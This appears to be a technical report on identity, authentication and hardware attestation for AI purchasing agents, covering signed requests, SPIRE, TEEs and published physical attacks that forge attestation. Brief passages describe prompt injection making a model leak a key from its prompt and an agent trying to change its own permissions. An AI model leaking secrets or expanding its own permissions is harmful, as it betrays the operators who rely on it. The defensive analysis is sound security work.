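Agents most commonly prove possession of a key with mutual TLS. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too. Each side signs a hash of the opening messages, which include new random values from both, so the handshake serves as the challenge and response. After that, everything that arrives over the connection comes from the holder of the key.

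This works well if the agent connects directly to the program that makes the decision, but large services are rarely set up that way. The supplier's website probably has a load balancer in front of it, a machine that receives connections and distributes the requests among several servers. The load balancer completes the TLS handshake with the agent, decrypts the order and sends it to the order service over a new connection. The order service therefore receives the load balancer's certificate, not the agent's. Passing on the agent's signature wouldn't help, because it covers the opening messages of the agent's connection to the load balancer.

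The load balancer can add a line with the agent's name to the request. The order service would then rely on the load balancer to supply the right name, and anyone who could reach the order service by another route could add the same line. This is often acceptable inside one company, but less so when the order passes through a marketplace or gateway that neither the wholesaler nor the supplier runs.

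The alternative is to sign each message, so that the proof travels with it. Three methods do this, and they differ in what the signature covers.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is for agents that already use OAuth access tokens. The authorisation server puts a hash of the agent's public key into the token. With each request, the agent sends the token and a signed proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief who copies the token can't produce the next proof. NIST's post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) recommends DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a dishonest gateway could change an order from 10 boxes to 1,000 and the proof would still verify.

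HTTP Message Signatures let an agent choose parts of a web request, including the body, and sign them together. The version for workloads requires the agent to sign the method, the path, a hash of the body and its identity token. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the `@request-target` component typically covers only the path and query, not the name of the site. If the agent signs an order addressed to `/orders` but leaves the site name unsigned, the same order could verify at every supplier that takes orders at `/orders`.

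WIMSE proof tokens come from the IETF's working group on workload identity. The agent holds a Workload Identity Token, which links its identifier to a public key much as a certificate does, and signs a short-lived proof token for each message. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. None of these fields covers the content of an order. The format doesn't depend on HTTP, so it also suits agents that communicate through message queues such as Kafka.

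| Method | What the agent signs | Does the proof survive a proxy? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The opening messages of one connection | No | Two services that connect directly |
| DPoP | A request's method and address, and a hash of the access token | Yes, if the address stays the same | Agents that already use OAuth |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Chosen parts of a request, including a hash of the body | Yes, if the proxy leaves those parts alone | Orders and payments |
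| WIMSE proof token | The recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token | Yes | Message queues and mixed protocols |

Unlike authentication with mutual TLS, a signed message isn't tied to the connection that carried it, so someone who captures the message can send it again. The supplier has to reject messages that are too old or meant for someone else, and remember the unique numbers it has recently seen so that it can reject repeats. For the purchasing agent, the sensible choice is to sign each complete order, including the site name, and send it over an ordinary encrypted connection.

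Some bots already sign their requests to public websites. Under *Web Bot Auth*, an experimental protocol built on HTTP Message Signatures, each bot's operator publishes a public key at a known address, where any website can fetch it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google uses the protocol to sign some requests from its Google-Agent fetcher. Because Google doesn't sign them all, a missing signature doesn't yet mean that a visitor is an impostor, and Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks such as IP addresses.

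### How SPIRE decides which program gets a credential

All these methods depend on the right program having received the key. A program could use a password to request its certificate, but the wholesaler would then have to protect the password and make sure it reached the right program. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, avoids the password by inspecting the program itself.

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs the certificates, and a helper on each machine. (The helper is called an "agent" in SPIRE, but it is unrelated to language models.) The helper must first prove to the server that it is running on one of the wholesaler's machines. In a cloud data centre, it can present a document, signed by the cloud provider, that gives the virtual machine's details, such as its account and region.

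The purchasing agent's runtime then asks the helper for a credential over a local channel, without presenting any secret. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and looks up facts about it, such as the user account it runs under and the location of the program file. It can also query the container system for the image digest, which is the hash of the container image. It compares these facts with entries that the wholesaler's administrators wrote at enrolment. The purchasing agent's entry might be:

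- Identifier: `spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/purchasing`
- Machine: any in the wholesaler's production cloud account
- User account: 1001
- Container image digest: the hash of the current release

If all the conditions are met, the helper obtains a certificate for a new key pair and gives the certificate and key pair to the runtime. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it about halfway through.

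These checks are good at keeping credentials away from the wrong programs on the wholesaler's own machines. A spreadsheet macro on an office laptop won't get the purchasing agent's certificate. But they leave out a great deal that matters to the supplier:

- The image digest covers only what is in the image. If the runtime loads its system prompt from a database and its spending policy from a separate disk, both can change while the digest stays the same. If another company hosts the model, SPIRE's checks don't touch it.
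- Administrators may leave the digest out of the entry, because it changes with every release. The remaining conditions then describe where the program runs and under what account, and any program there will satisfy them.
- The helper checks at particular moments. An attacker who takes over the process at 10:05 will have a valid certificate until it expires, and the renewal check may find nothing wrong, because the image hasn't changed.
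- The helper relies on what the operating system and container system report. Someone with full control of the machine can falsify those reports, and the wholesaler has full control of its own machines.

Because of the last gap, SPIRE protects the wholesaler from outsiders but doesn't protect the supplier from the wholesaler. Closing that gap requires evidence that the machine's owner can't forge, such as a hardware quote.

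The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model. Services would validate these claims every time the agent did something critical, which would shorten the time between checks. But a signature on a model file shows only who approved the file, so someone would still have to verify that the agent is using it.

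### How long a stolen credential works

The case for one-hour certificates is mostly arithmetic. Let L be a credential's lifetime. If theft is equally likely at every moment of that lifetime and nobody notices, the time left to the thief is anywhere between 0 and L, and on average it is

L / 2

A stolen 90-day token can therefore be misused for 45 days on average, 2,160 times as long as the 30-minute average for a stolen one-hour credential.

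SPIRE replaces a one-hour certificate after about 30 minutes, so a thief who copies the certificate and key while they are in use has between 30 and 60 minutes to use them, or 45 on average. Detection mostly helps with long-lived tokens. If a token lasts L days, and the wholesaler always notices a theft after D days and can revoke the token at once, the average period of misuse falls to D − D²/(2L) days. For a 90-day token and ten days to notice, that is about 9.4 days instead of 45.

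Two of the assumptions matter more than these corrections. The first is that the thief steals once and leaves. An intruder who stays on the machine can collect every new certificate as it arrives, so the lifetime hardly matters. The second is that little can happen in half an hour, which was reasonable when people typed in orders. A script that places one €5,000 order a minute can spend €150,000 in 30 minutes without breaking the limit on any single order. So the supplier should also limit the total an agent can spend in an hour or a day.

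### Four common failures and their signs

In its August post, NIST lists practices that it calls familiar from decades of identity management. It drew them from comments on its February concept paper and from other discussions with people who build and use agents. The post gives no figures for how common the practices are. Companies that sell identity products publish survey figures, but they have a reason to make the problem look large, and their respondents may not be typical. A wholesaler can learn more about its exposure by searching its own systems.

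**People share their credentials with agents.** This is often the easiest way to get started. A buyer at the wholesaler gives the agent her password for the supplier's website, and the agent logs in as her. The supplier's records then attribute every order to her, including the ones she never saw. NIST is particularly concerned about transactions that need non-repudiation, meaning proof that prevents a person from later denying what they did. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's own account also makes the agent's actions look like the user's, and it gives the agent access to everything the user can reach.

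An agent may be using a person's account if the account is active through the night, keeps placing orders while its owner is on holiday, or is in use from an office and a data centre at the same time. The solution is to give the agent its own credential, but NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. NIST sees a harder problem with consumers, because a shop has little control over which agents its customers choose and may not be able to tell the agents from the customers.

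**Agents use static API keys.** Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern, a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves, because they are bearer tokens, convey no identity and are hard to replace. NIST adds that they give broad access to a service and often sit unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. The easiest sign of the problem to find is a key that has no expiry date or that somebody created two years ago for a test. The wholesaler can also check whether a stolen key would work by copying the key to another machine and trying it there.

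If an old service accepts only a static key, the agent can use its main credential to authenticate to an exchange service, which gives it a separate credential for the old service. The static key may still exist, but the agent doesn't have to store it.

**The model can read the key.** Developers sometimes paste a key into the system prompt or let a tool return one in its output. A prompt injection can then cause the model to reveal it. Users can also give the model a key. MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password, and MCP's specification warns against using elicitation to request sensitive information.

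A wholesaler whose AI agent places orders should search its stored prompts, tool outputs and conversation logs for strings that look like keys, which would suggest that a key has been exposed. It can also plant a fake key where the model might find it and set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use it. If only the runtime handles the real key, as Kasselman and colleagues require, the key stays secret, but an attacker may still be able to trick the model into choosing a bad order, which the runtime would then sign.

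**Many instances share one key.** If the wholesaler puts a private key in its container image, every copy of the agent has the key, and so does anyone who can download the image. The supplier can't rely on the instance numbers in the orders, because copy 2 can sign an order as copy 3. Revoking the key stops all the copies at once, so the wholesaler will be reluctant to revoke it.

Simultaneous signatures from several machines under one key indicate that the key is shared. Numbering the orders also helps detect sharing, because if two different orders arrive as number 418 under the same key, at least two programs are using it. The issuer can fix this by certifying a separate key for each copy of the agent and putting the instance number in the certificate. All the certificates can still contain the same agent identifier, and the supplier can block one copy without blocking the others.

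### The AIMS draft

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and colleagues, is the closest thing to a common plan for all this. It began in March 2026 with four authors, from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity, and by July it had two more, from OpenAI and Okta. The WIMSE working group then adopted it, and in September draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced it. By adopting the draft, the group took on the work but did not approve a standard.

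AIMS (Agent Identity Management System) is a conceptual model that a company can implement with one or more products. In the July text, it is a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below it. Identifiers are at the bottom, followed by credentials, provisioning (issue and renewal), authentication and authorisation. Monitoring is above these, and policy and compliance apply to the whole system.

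The draft treats an agent as a workload and applies SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth to it, without defining new protocols. It requires every agent to have a credential that is cryptographically tied to its identifier, and every credential to have an expiry time. It leaves other matters to the operator, including how thoroughly to check an agent before issuing a credential. The result of the check can affect the credential's lifetime and attributes, as well as whether it is issued at all. For example, an issuer might give the purchasing agent a one-hour certificate if it runs in the wholesaler's data centre, but only a ten-minute one with fewer attributes if it runs on a developer's laptop.

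Treating agents as workloads is practical because companies already have tools that issue certificates to thousands of short-lived programs. However, a conventional workload does roughly the same thing every day, while an agent might compare prices in the morning and try to change its own permissions in the afternoon, with the same certificate equally valid both times.

### Extending existing standards or starting afresh

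That difference is central to a dispute over whether agents need new identity standards. NIST received around 650 emailed responses to its concept paper, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. Galluzzo called the larger camp, which wants to adapt existing standards, "evolutionary" and the other "revolutionary", but the article gives no count for either. The project set out from the start to apply existing standards, which may have attracted people who already favoured them. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has since released a summary of the comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI).

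Those who want to extend existing standards argue that most of the problem is old. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agentic AI is an evolution and not a new paradigm, and that new work should focus on what makes it unique, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports. Kasselman and colleagues add that designers of many new schemes unknowingly reinvent existing mechanisms, which duplicates work and leads to products that can't communicate with each other. NIST also favors extending existing standards in its August post.

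Few people claim that the existing standards are sufficient. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reports that respondents to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security agreed that SP 800-63, NIST's digital identity guidelines, is the foundation but is incomplete for agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, complained in its submission that current AI practices frequently violate basic security principles. If so, some of the damage comes from people not using the standards they already have, and new standards wouldn't fix that.

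On the other side, Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that identity systems designed for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents. It wants to treat agents as a third class of actor with their own authorisation model, and has written specifications for this. A commenter from the company Hushmesh argues below NIST's August post that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and key management, and that a relying party has to trust all of them. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. The commenter concludes that agents need a new foundation in which other parties can verify each dependency.

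The Hushmesh argument is right about SPIRE's limits. A supplier that accepts the wholesaler's certificate is trusting the wholesaler's server, its administrators and whatever they wrote in the enrolment entry. But these limits don't require starting over, since AIMS already allows a credential to carry evidence about the software and machine. Companies on both sides sell what they recommend, so commercial interest isn't a reason to favour either side.

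For authentication alone, extending the standards looks like the better choice. A signature works the same way whether a person, a payroll program or a language model chose the message, and nothing in the objections suggests that agents need a different kind of proof. The known gap is that it's unclear whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running copy of it, and the working groups can fix that with a more precise definition. The objections about authorisation are much stronger. One reader of NIST's post complains that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there, which is true even of an agent that has authenticated perfectly.

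Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings in September on whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold, partly because software agents now act with less direct human involvement. The proposals under discussion are at different stages, and the group can discuss a proposal without adopting it as a standard.

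A token can name both a user and an agent without proving that the agent sent it. OAuth's token exchange standard lets an issuer put the user in a field called `sub` and the agent in a field called `act` (for "actor"). If a buyer asks the purchasing agent to order tape, the token can record that the agent is acting for her, and the supplier can log both names. This is much better than letting the agent log in as the buyer. But the token is a record of delegation, so it is part of authorisation and helps the supplier decide whether to allow the order. If it is a bearer token, a thief can present it unchanged. To prove that it is the agent named in `act`, the sender still has to sign something fresh with the agent's own key.

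## Attesting the code: how a machine proves what it runs

SPIRE's checks rely on reports from the operating system, which the wholesaler controls. Remote attestation replaces those reports with hashes that the hardware signs. The supplier, or a service it trusts, then compares the signed hashes with those of approved software.

### Measuring each stage before it runs

When a server starts, the first code it runs comes from memory that is very hard to rewrite, such as a read-only chip. Before this code starts the next program, it hashes that program and stores the hash, called a measurement, where the program can't change it. That program then does the same for the one after it. No earlier code could have measured the first code, so it belongs to the hardware root of trust, the part of the machine that a checker has to trust without evidence.

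*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (IETF RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a ROM, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The ROM measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel could then measure an application. A malicious bootloader that measured itself could record the hash of a legitimate one, but here the ROM records its real hash before it runs. The bootloader can still falsify the measurements of whatever loads later, so a checker should stop trusting the record at the first measurement it doesn't recognise.

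The measurements go into a register, a small store in the processor or in a separate security chip. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, usually zero, each time the machine restarts. After three components with measurements m1, m2 and m3, it contains

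H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3)

SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, but a toy function shows the same behaviour. Let H multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits. Suppose the firmware's measurement is 12, the kernel's is 45 and the measurement of the agent's container image is 83:

1. Firmware: 7 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the register contains 12.
2. Kernel: 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so it contains 29.
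3. Container image: 7 × 29 + 83 = 286, so it contains 86.

A change to any component, or to their order, gives a different final value:

| Change | Register after each component |
|---|---|
| None | 12, 29, **86** |
| Firmware measures 13 | 13, 36, **35** |
| Kernel measures 46 | 12, 30, **93** |
| Container image measures 84 | 12, 29, **87** |
| Container image loads before the kernel | 12, 67, **14** |

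The order in which programs start can matter for security. For example, if a firewall starts after the agent, the agent is unprotected for the first few seconds, even though both programs are approved.

The toy function is easy to cheat. An attacker who has installed the kernel that measures 46 needs only a third component that measures 76, because 7 × 30 + 76 = 286, which brings the register back to 86. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that leads to a particular final value would take around 2^256 attempts by brute force.

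The checker can't tell from the final value which component was wrong, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists the measurements in order. The checker repeats the calculation from the log. If the result matches the register, the checker can trust the log and examine each entry separately. The log needs no separate protection, because any change to it would produce a different result.

### From the quote to a verdict

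RFC 9334 describes an endorser in addition to the attester (here the wholesaler's server), the verifier and the relying party (the supplier). The endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the hardware measures software correctly and keeps its signing key secret. Somebody must also provide the reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should have. One company can have several roles, so the supplier could run its own verifier.

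A check might go as follows:

1. The verifier sends the server a new nonce.
2. The server's hardware signs a quote that contains the nonce, the measurements and the version of its own firmware.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already has.
4. It checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, so that the server can't reuse a quote from before somebody changed the software.
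5. It compares the measurements with the reference values, and the firmware version with the latest security patches.
6. It sends its result to the supplier, which decides whether to accept the order.

Intel lists similar checks for its own quotes and lets the verifier choose which to run. So if the wholesaler tells the supplier that its quote "verified", the supplier should ask what the verifier checked. Checking only the certificate chain shows that a genuine Intel processor signed the quote, but not what code the processor was running.

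The result can reach the supplier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the wholesaler's server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any supplier that asks. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the supplier, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model is convenient for a wholesaler with fifty suppliers, but the result may be hours old when a supplier sees it. A background check can be fresh for each order, but it requires the verifier to be online and may reveal details of the wholesaler's software to the supplier.

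Either way, the supplier has to trust the verifier. The supplier can store the verifier's public key in advance, and for more assurance it can ask the verifier to attest its own software first. If the wholesaler provided the reference values, a match shows only that the server runs the software the wholesaler listed, so the supplier still needs to know what that software does.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

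Measured boot records what a machine loaded, but on an ordinary server an administrator can later change a program in memory without changing the register. The record also covers the whole machine, including the host's operating system and drivers, so a cloud provider that updates a driver changes the measurements for every customer.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) helps with both problems. The processor isolates some of the running software from the rest of the machine and from its administrators, and the quote mainly covers what is inside the TEE. The host still supplies the network connection and the disk, and it can switch the software off, but it shouldn't be able to read or alter the software's memory.

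Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, never has. According to Intel, TDX also protects the integrity of the virtual machine's processor state. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single program, so much less software inside the TEE has to be trusted. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use for complex programs, because a TDX virtual machine runs a standard operating system.

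A large language model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), outside the CPU's protection. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts its traffic with the CPU. A remote party checks a TDX quote for the virtual machine and an attestation report for the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation chain has passed. Identifying the model's weights takes further measurements.

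The protection depends on the GPU's generation. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections to other GPUs. The newer B100 encrypts both. A supplier that sees "confidential GPU" in an attestation result should therefore check the GPU's model.

### What confidential inference costs

Published measurements of how much time encryption takes vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on Intel processors and an H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared two models on Google's cloud with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid used eight of Nvidia's newer B200s.

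| Source | Hardware and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU, one socket, Llama 2 | Up to about 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s, standard software | 30–40% |
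| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report the losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential figure. The table divides by the ordinary figure, which is more common. They also found that users waited 21.8 percent longer for the first token with the smaller model and 27.8 percent longer with the larger one. They recommend reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a starting point for similar systems.

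Asad and Grunseid explain the gap between 1 and 40 percent by arguing that confidential mode slows communication with the GPU but hardly slows its calculations. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a synthetic test, one step of text generation needed about 181 commands. Confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent them one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded them in advance and sent them as one batch. If they are right, operators can avoid most of the slowdown by changing their software. However, Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have an interest in a low figure, and Chrapek and colleagues had some support from Intel.

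These studies measure speed, not security. Asad and Grunseid assume the protection works and don't time attestation or the startup of a confidential virtual machine. Wang and colleagues disabled Secure Boot, so they don't claim that their configuration was fully secure.

The purchasing agent handles a few orders at a time, so even the higher overheads would be tolerable. The wholesaler may not need a GPU either. Chrapek and colleagues found that with small models and light workloads, a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with a TEE. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared as batches or inputs grew, and models too large for one CPU socket had much higher overheads, 12 to 24 percent with TDX.

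### From a hash to readable source

If the quote is valid and every measurement matches, the supplier knows that the server loaded a container image with a certain hash. But it can't tell from the hash whether the program checks the spending limit. To find that out, somebody has to connect the hash to source code that a person can read.

This is hard because compiling the same source twice often produces different files. The compiler may insert the date, a folder name or a random number, and another version of the compiler may arrange the instructions differently. A reproducible build keeps all of these the same, so anyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same file. An auditor can then read the code, build it, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in the quote. Without a reproducible build, the auditor has to trust the wholesaler's statement about which source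 it used or work backwards from the compiled program.

The same problem affects software the wholesaler didn't write. On a rented server, the cloud provider supplies the firmware that runs first inside the protected virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, compares the large providers. Google publishes its firmware files and signs their measurements but doesn't publish the source, and outsiders can't reproduce the build. Microsoft has published the source of the equivalent layer in Azure but offers no way to show that the running version was built from it. In both cases, a customer can confirm that the provider's intended firmware is running but must trust the provider's account of what it does.

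The measurements may also be incomplete. According to the same post, Google doesn't sign reference values for some tables that the host passes to the virtual machine at start-up, even though the virtual machine's kernel executes code in them. Correct hashes for the firmware and the kernel wouldn't reveal a malicious table.

Even when all the source code is public, a provider could give most customers the published release and one customer a different release with a back door. To make this harder, the provider can add the hash of every release to a public append-only log, which nobody can edit without being detected, and customers can refuse to deal with any machine whose measurements aren't in it. The provider can still release bad software, but it has to log that release, so researchers can find it.

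A wholesaler is unlikely to publish the code that decides how much it pays for packing tape. It could instead show the source to an auditor that its suppliers trust. The auditor would build the image and sign a statement that the release with the image's hash enforces the spending limit. The suppliers would then depend on the auditor's competence, but they wouldn't have to rely on the wholesaler's own claim.

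### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a large system that combines attestation with a public log. Its servers handle requests that Apple's AI features send to the cloud from iPhones and other devices. Before sending a request, the device checks what software the server is running. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), it will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and to record the releases in an append-only log.

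Willison considered this the most impressive part of the design. He asked how users can be sure that a later code change won't break their privacy, since an audit covers one version and Apple could install another the next day. With the log, devices would send data to the new version only after it appeared in the public log.

A log wouldn't help much if administrators could alter the servers after attestation. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore requires that the servers have no privileged interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even during a serious outage. There must also be no way to add one by loading more software while a server runs. An attacker also shouldn't be able to target a particular user's data without attempting a broad compromise of the system.

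Publishing images is only useful if people examine them. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple released a security guide, inspection tools and a virtual research lab. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company also pays for vulnerability reports, based on what an attacker could do and how it would affect users. An image is compiled software, so it is harder to read than source code, but researchers can study the same file that the servers run.

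Private Cloud Compute is easier to organise than attestation between a wholesaler and a supplier. Apple designs the servers, writes their software and writes the software on the device that checks them. It can issue one update that makes every device require the server software to be in the log. The supplier may deal with hundreds of wholesalers, each with its own agent, and would need somebody to examine each agent. However, Apple's users have to trust one company for both the servers and the check. The design protects them well against a rogue administrator or a secret change to the server software, but less well against a flaw in Apple's hardware or a dishonest update to their own phones.

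### What the supplier has to trust

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. The supplier has to assume that the manufacturer designed the chip properly and that nobody else has its signing keys. Anyone with a valid signing key can write a quote for software that isn't running anywhere. In the post, the Ritual engineer suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root keys for the processors they sell, and that a government could force them to hand over keys, but labels this speculative.

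The supplier also depends on firmware patches. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports a flaw that let someone with control of the host run malicious code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD rated it medium severity and released updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers published it in January 2026. Another flaw, made public in April 2026, let a host forge SEV-SNP attestation reports without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD has issued firmware updates for three generations of processors.

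A patch protects the supplier only if the verifier requires it. Intel calls its process for this TCB Recovery ("TCB" stands for trusted computing base, everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure). According to its *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel adds the updated components to the trusted set, and operators must install them before relying parties can check for them through attestation. A verifier that still accepts last year's firmware will approve machines with known flaws, but rejecting it immediately may cut off honest wholesalers whose cloud provider is slow to update.

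Manufacturers also exclude some attacks from what their products are meant to stop. A 2026 research tool called TDXRay can trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses, and this may reveal something about its data. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classed such techniques as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advised developers to write software that doesn't leak information in this way.

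The last assumption is about who has physical access to the server. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who possesses a device can attack it in ways that others can't, so a verifier may want to trust a device on its own premises but not an identical one elsewhere. Before late 2025, many TEE users paid little attention to this risk.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat TEEs when the attacker has physical access to the server. The first two affected older servers, while TEE.fail worked on current ones, including those with TDX and AMD's latest version of SEV-SNP.

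The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks showed that a valid quote does not guarantee that it comes from a properly protected machine. Researchers extracted signing keys using equipment that cost around $1,000, then forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Because the forged quote had a genuine signature and certificate chain, a verifier that followed every step correctly would still accept it. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also control the server's operating system kernel. This requirement is an obstacle for an outsider but not for the server's owner.

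Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it had no plans to provide mitigations, and that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

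The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers or other customers. An attacker would have to get past guards and biometric locks, or recruit an employee, and tamper with a running machine without anyone noticing. But the supplier is worried about the wholesaler. If the wholesaler keeps the server in its own building, it has all the access it needs to tamper with it, so a quote from that server is weak evidence of what it runs. The same quote is stronger evidence if the server is in a cloud provider's data centre that the wholesaler can't enter, because the wholesaler would need an accomplice there.

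A TDX quote doesn't normally show where the server is. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download Google's firmware and run it on a machine in a basement, and the quote will look just like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in its cloud. Amazon's Nitro also ties its attestations to Amazon, but it lacks the memory encryption of a TEE, so customers have to trust Amazon itself.

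Intel is working on a general solution. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a machine belongs to a named owner. The format builds on CoRIM, a draft IETF standard for reference values and endorsements. Each Intel machine with SGX or TDX has an identifier that appears in its evidence. The owner, or somebody who vouches for the owner, signs the statement, which links this identifier to a name such as `csp.example`. If the identifier in the statement matches the one in the evidence, the verifier adds the owner's name to its result.

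The proposal was still an individual draft in July 2026, and the first release of Intel's tool for it could only extract the identifiers, according to a post by Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum. Intel's tool will make statements valid for five years by default. The draft recommends shorter periods because a machine can change hands and the format has no built-in way to revoke a statement.

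Ownership statements don't repair the hardware, and researchers have continued to find problems with it. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented another physical attack, which can forge attestation evidence on TDX but has more limited effects on AMD's processors. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the equipment costs less than $200 and that no simple software patch can fix the weakness. As with earlier attacks, Intel and AMD said this one was outside their threat models.

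With these statements, the supplier could at least require the purchasing agent to run on a machine owned by a cloud provider the supplier trusts. The supplier would need a list of acceptable owners, because the wholesaler could sign a valid statement for its own server.

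## Attesting the model, policy and tools

Suppose the wholesaler's server is in a cloud data centre, its quote is genuine, and the hash of its container image matches a release that an auditor has read. The supplier knows which program started, but not which model it loaded. Model weights are large, so operators often keep them outside the image and give the program only the address of a storage folder. The system prompt and the spending policy may be outside the image too.

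The image hash in the quote stays the same when somebody edits a settings file. The same image might start with the approved model and a limit of €5,000 on Monday, then with a cheaper model and a limit of €50,000 on Tuesday after a two-line edit.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends TEEs for this problem and includes the model weights and execution context in what their attestation covers. The attestation covers these only if a program inside the TEE measures them when they arrive, because the processor does not detect that a file downloaded after start-up contains a model.

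So the image needs a loader that hashes every file before the agent uses it, then adds the hash to the register so that it appears in the next quote. The auditor must check that the loader does this for every file. The image's own hash still matters because it is the supplier's reason for trusting the loader's measurements.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the agent but does not measure the container or the host. Just before each run, a monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and the hash of its system prompt with values recorded at set-up, and it refuses to run the agent if any of them differ. The design exists only as a simulation, in which one process makes all the comparisons and signs nothing. This is enough to test the logic, but on a real server, anyone who could replace the model could probably replace the monitor too.

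### What the measurements must cover

A change to any of these components can change what the purchasing agent buys:

| Component | What it does | A change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's outputs | Somebody loads a copy trained to favour one seller |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights for a particular job | An adapter for stationery replaces the one for packaging |
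| Quantisation | Stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory | The model confuses long part numbers more often |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes | A mismatched version garbles prices |
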